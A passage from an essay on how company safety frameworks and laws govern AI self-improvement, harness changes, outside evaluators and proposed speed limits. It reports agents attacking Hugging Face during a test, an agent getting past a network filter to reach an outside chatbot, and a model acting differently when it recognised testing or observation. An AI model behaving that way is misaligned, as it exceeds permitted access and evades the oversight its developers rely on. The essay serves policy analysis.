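The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two thresholds for AI research. A model crosses one if its use has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with earlier years. It crosses the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. When tests suggest a model is near a threshold, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

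Google's framework relies on safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Google reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold. For the most advanced levels of AI research ability, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. This internal-use review is particularly relevant to search loops, because a loop that improves training code would run inside the company, possibly long before any release.

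OpenAI applied the same idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). A safety case for release comes too late to prevent harm during training, when a model may already be using tools and trying to reach other computers.

### When only the harness changes

Assessors who tested Shah and Kathrotia's bug-fixing model only in its first harness would have greatly underestimated its ability. The three policies address this problem differently.

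None of the triggers in Anthropic's policy mentions a harness, but a better harness could still matter indirectly. The company's next Risk Report has to cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, so an old model could come under review if a new harness made that use possible. A harness that sped up research enough would also count toward the "dramatic acceleration" test, which measures progress regardless of which part of the system produced it.

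OpenAI's framework comes closer to covering harness changes directly. It covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, including important ones used only inside the company. It also covers deployment changes to an existing model, such as significant new features, that make earlier safety reports out of date. A major harness change could meet either condition, but OpenAI judges whether the change is significant.

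Google tries to anticipate the problem by testing models with the kind of scaffolding that users are likely to build. These tests are only as good as the scaffolding available at the time, and a search might find much better scaffolding six months later.

Reviewing every harness edit would be impractical, but a developer could repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities at fixed intervals, using the best harness found so far, and again whenever a search produces a large gain on held-out tasks. The tests at fixed intervals would catch a series of small improvements, even if none seemed significant alone.

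### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The developer has to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can restrict it or order its withdrawal from the European market.

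The act's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and signing it gives developers a recognized way to show that they meet the act's requirements. Signatories submit a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market, usually with input from independent assessors. They must also update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, and the code's examples include access to new tools and more computing power while the model runs. Either change could come from a harness search, so this is the clearest case in these laws and policies where a harness change could require a developer to act, though small edits wouldn't require an update.

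California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models whose training used more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Its strictest requirements are for developers with annual revenue above \$500 million, who must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A new harness around unchanged weights probably wouldn't count as a modified model.

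California can seek a penalty of up to \$1 million for each violation of SB 53. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in \$500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Bad publicity may deter developers more than the penalty does.

SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it publishes under the law, so the choice of document matters. According to its scaling policy, Anthropic handles such requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves the same purpose. It covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

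In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance document has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could fully follow that document while breaking a stricter promise in its voluntary policy, and SB 53 might offer no remedy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach of requiring disclosure. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

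Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It isn't a law, and the companies can't be taken to court for breaking it.

| Text | Binding? | Can a better harness trigger review? | Who can stop a release? |
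|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No | Indirectly | Anthropic's executives, and sometimes its board and trust |
| OpenAI's framework | No | Yes, if OpenAI considers the change significant | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Only through later tests | Google's internal bodies |
| EU AI Act and code | The act is, the code is voluntary | Yes, under the code, if capabilities change materially | The developer, or the Commission afterward |
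| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if the developer's framework says so | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Only if the developer's framework says so | The developer |
| White House accord | No | Not specifically | The developer |

### Who stopped OpenAI's models?

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how this authority works. In July, the company found that a group of its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers.

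The outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, the model recognized that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and the testers could influence that decision but had no authority over it.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. A week later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, that model had not reliably kept to the tasks it was allowed to do.

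OpenAI made all of these decisions itself, including the decision to resume. The pauses are good evidence that a developer's managers can still stop a training run and will sometimes accept the delay. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if managers and outside assessors disagreed. In the one case where the assessors had serious doubts, the company went ahead.

### Could a model approve its own release?

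These policies and laws assign decisions about training and release to people or committees, or hold the company responsible for the result. None explicitly prohibits a model from approving its own training or release. Anthropic's policy names two human officials to make the decision, so letting Claude decide would break the policy. California and the EU regulate the developer, which would remain responsible if it let a model decide.

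Some rules and recommendations address the related danger that AI systems will undermine human oversight. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for models that get around oversight during internal use, and the EU code treats loss of control as a systemic risk. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry, saying that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers should consider the possibility that those systems have manipulated the evidence.

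Anthropic's August Risk Report already contains a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude's opinion may be useful, and the executives still decide. But if models run the tests, write the report and review it, the people who sign it may have only formal authority, and a rule requiring a human signature would not prevent this.

### Assessors inside the company

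Outside assessors could give executives and the public a second source of evidence. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a permanent team of outside "embedded evaluators" the same kind of access as its employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Examining the training process matters for search loops because a test of the finished model might not reveal who or what had changed the training code.

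Anthropic adopted the proposal first. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work inside the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company computers, office space and internal tools. They can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or, as a rule, the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

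Other assessors have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before publishing. A middle tier of assessors gets more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks to look for trouble early, because a large bank understands its own risks better than an outsider can. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. METR can see and publish, but Anthropic decided to let it in and still decides what to release.

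Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire* questions how independent the assessors can be. Anthropic requires that assessors own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. METR's team doesn't share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. These rules reduce conflicts of interest, but the team still needs Anthropic's goodwill for its access.

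Some skeptics of METR's November estimate complained that Anthropic had redacted so much data from the public version that they couldn't check how METR reached its conclusion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for giving assessors access, but says neither has let them see everything an employee could.

### Amodei's proposed speed limit

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for a law on leading AI developers: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded assessors, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of progress. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo*, companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally,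 and when they release it. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable.

The speed limit is aimed at a model that builds its successor without human involvement. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. If a company finished such a model every four months, the wait would take up half to three-quarters of that time, although the company could continue its research with older models.

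The proposal therefore limits when a model can influence its successors, even if people approve every change. As described, though, the wait starts with a new model, so a search that greatly improved an older model's harness wouldn't seem to start another wait. A company might continue to accelerate its research that way.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these ideas voluntarily. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has also moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will use the extra time to protect the weights and improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Sambad English's *Anthropic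 postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Anthropic presents these measures as experiments, so it can end them.

### Voluntary control or binding rules?

The best argument for voluntary control is that companies can act quickly and on information that nobody else has. OpenAI stopped a training run soon after its agent got past the filter, while a regulator would first have had to learn about the incident. Amodei also argues that competition spreads good practices. He writes that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, other companies become more interested in adopting it.

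Competition can also discourage companies from slowing down. Rodriguez argues that a company that slows down alone risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have clauses that reflect this pressure. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Scientific American reports that skeptics see the companies' warnings partly as business strategy.

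Binding rules would apply to every company, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. They would also cover developers that have no interest in setting a good example. But lawmakers would have to write rules for dangers that are hard to measure, and Amodei's essay doesn't propose values for the capability thresholds that would block training. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop an uncooperative company from gaming them.

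Rules that are too broad could also block useful work. *Iron Makes Iron* warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to restrict the ordinary use of AI to improve AI, which has a long history. For example, a ban on any model editing training code would have blocked AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, even though that rule gave the search no authority over Gemini. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, two researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend that the US government prepare now to slow automated AI research and decide later whether to do so. They favor measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

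Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Senator Bernie Sanders would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian governments might then build such systems first.

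Companies also lobby to change these laws. According to Mowshowitz, a draft federal bill from Anthropic that leaked in the fall would have overridden significant parts of state law. He also reports criticism that the bill would have made it very hard for the government to block a model. In his November essay, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

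There is more agreement on the narrower question of who should be in charge. *Iron Makes Iron* opposes broad limits on AI research but would support laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development. Amodei wants a speed limit for much the same reason. A law could require named people to approve each large training run and release, and to show that they understood the evidence. Such a law would be easier to write than a limit on the pace of progress, but someone would still have to check that the approvals were not just a formality.
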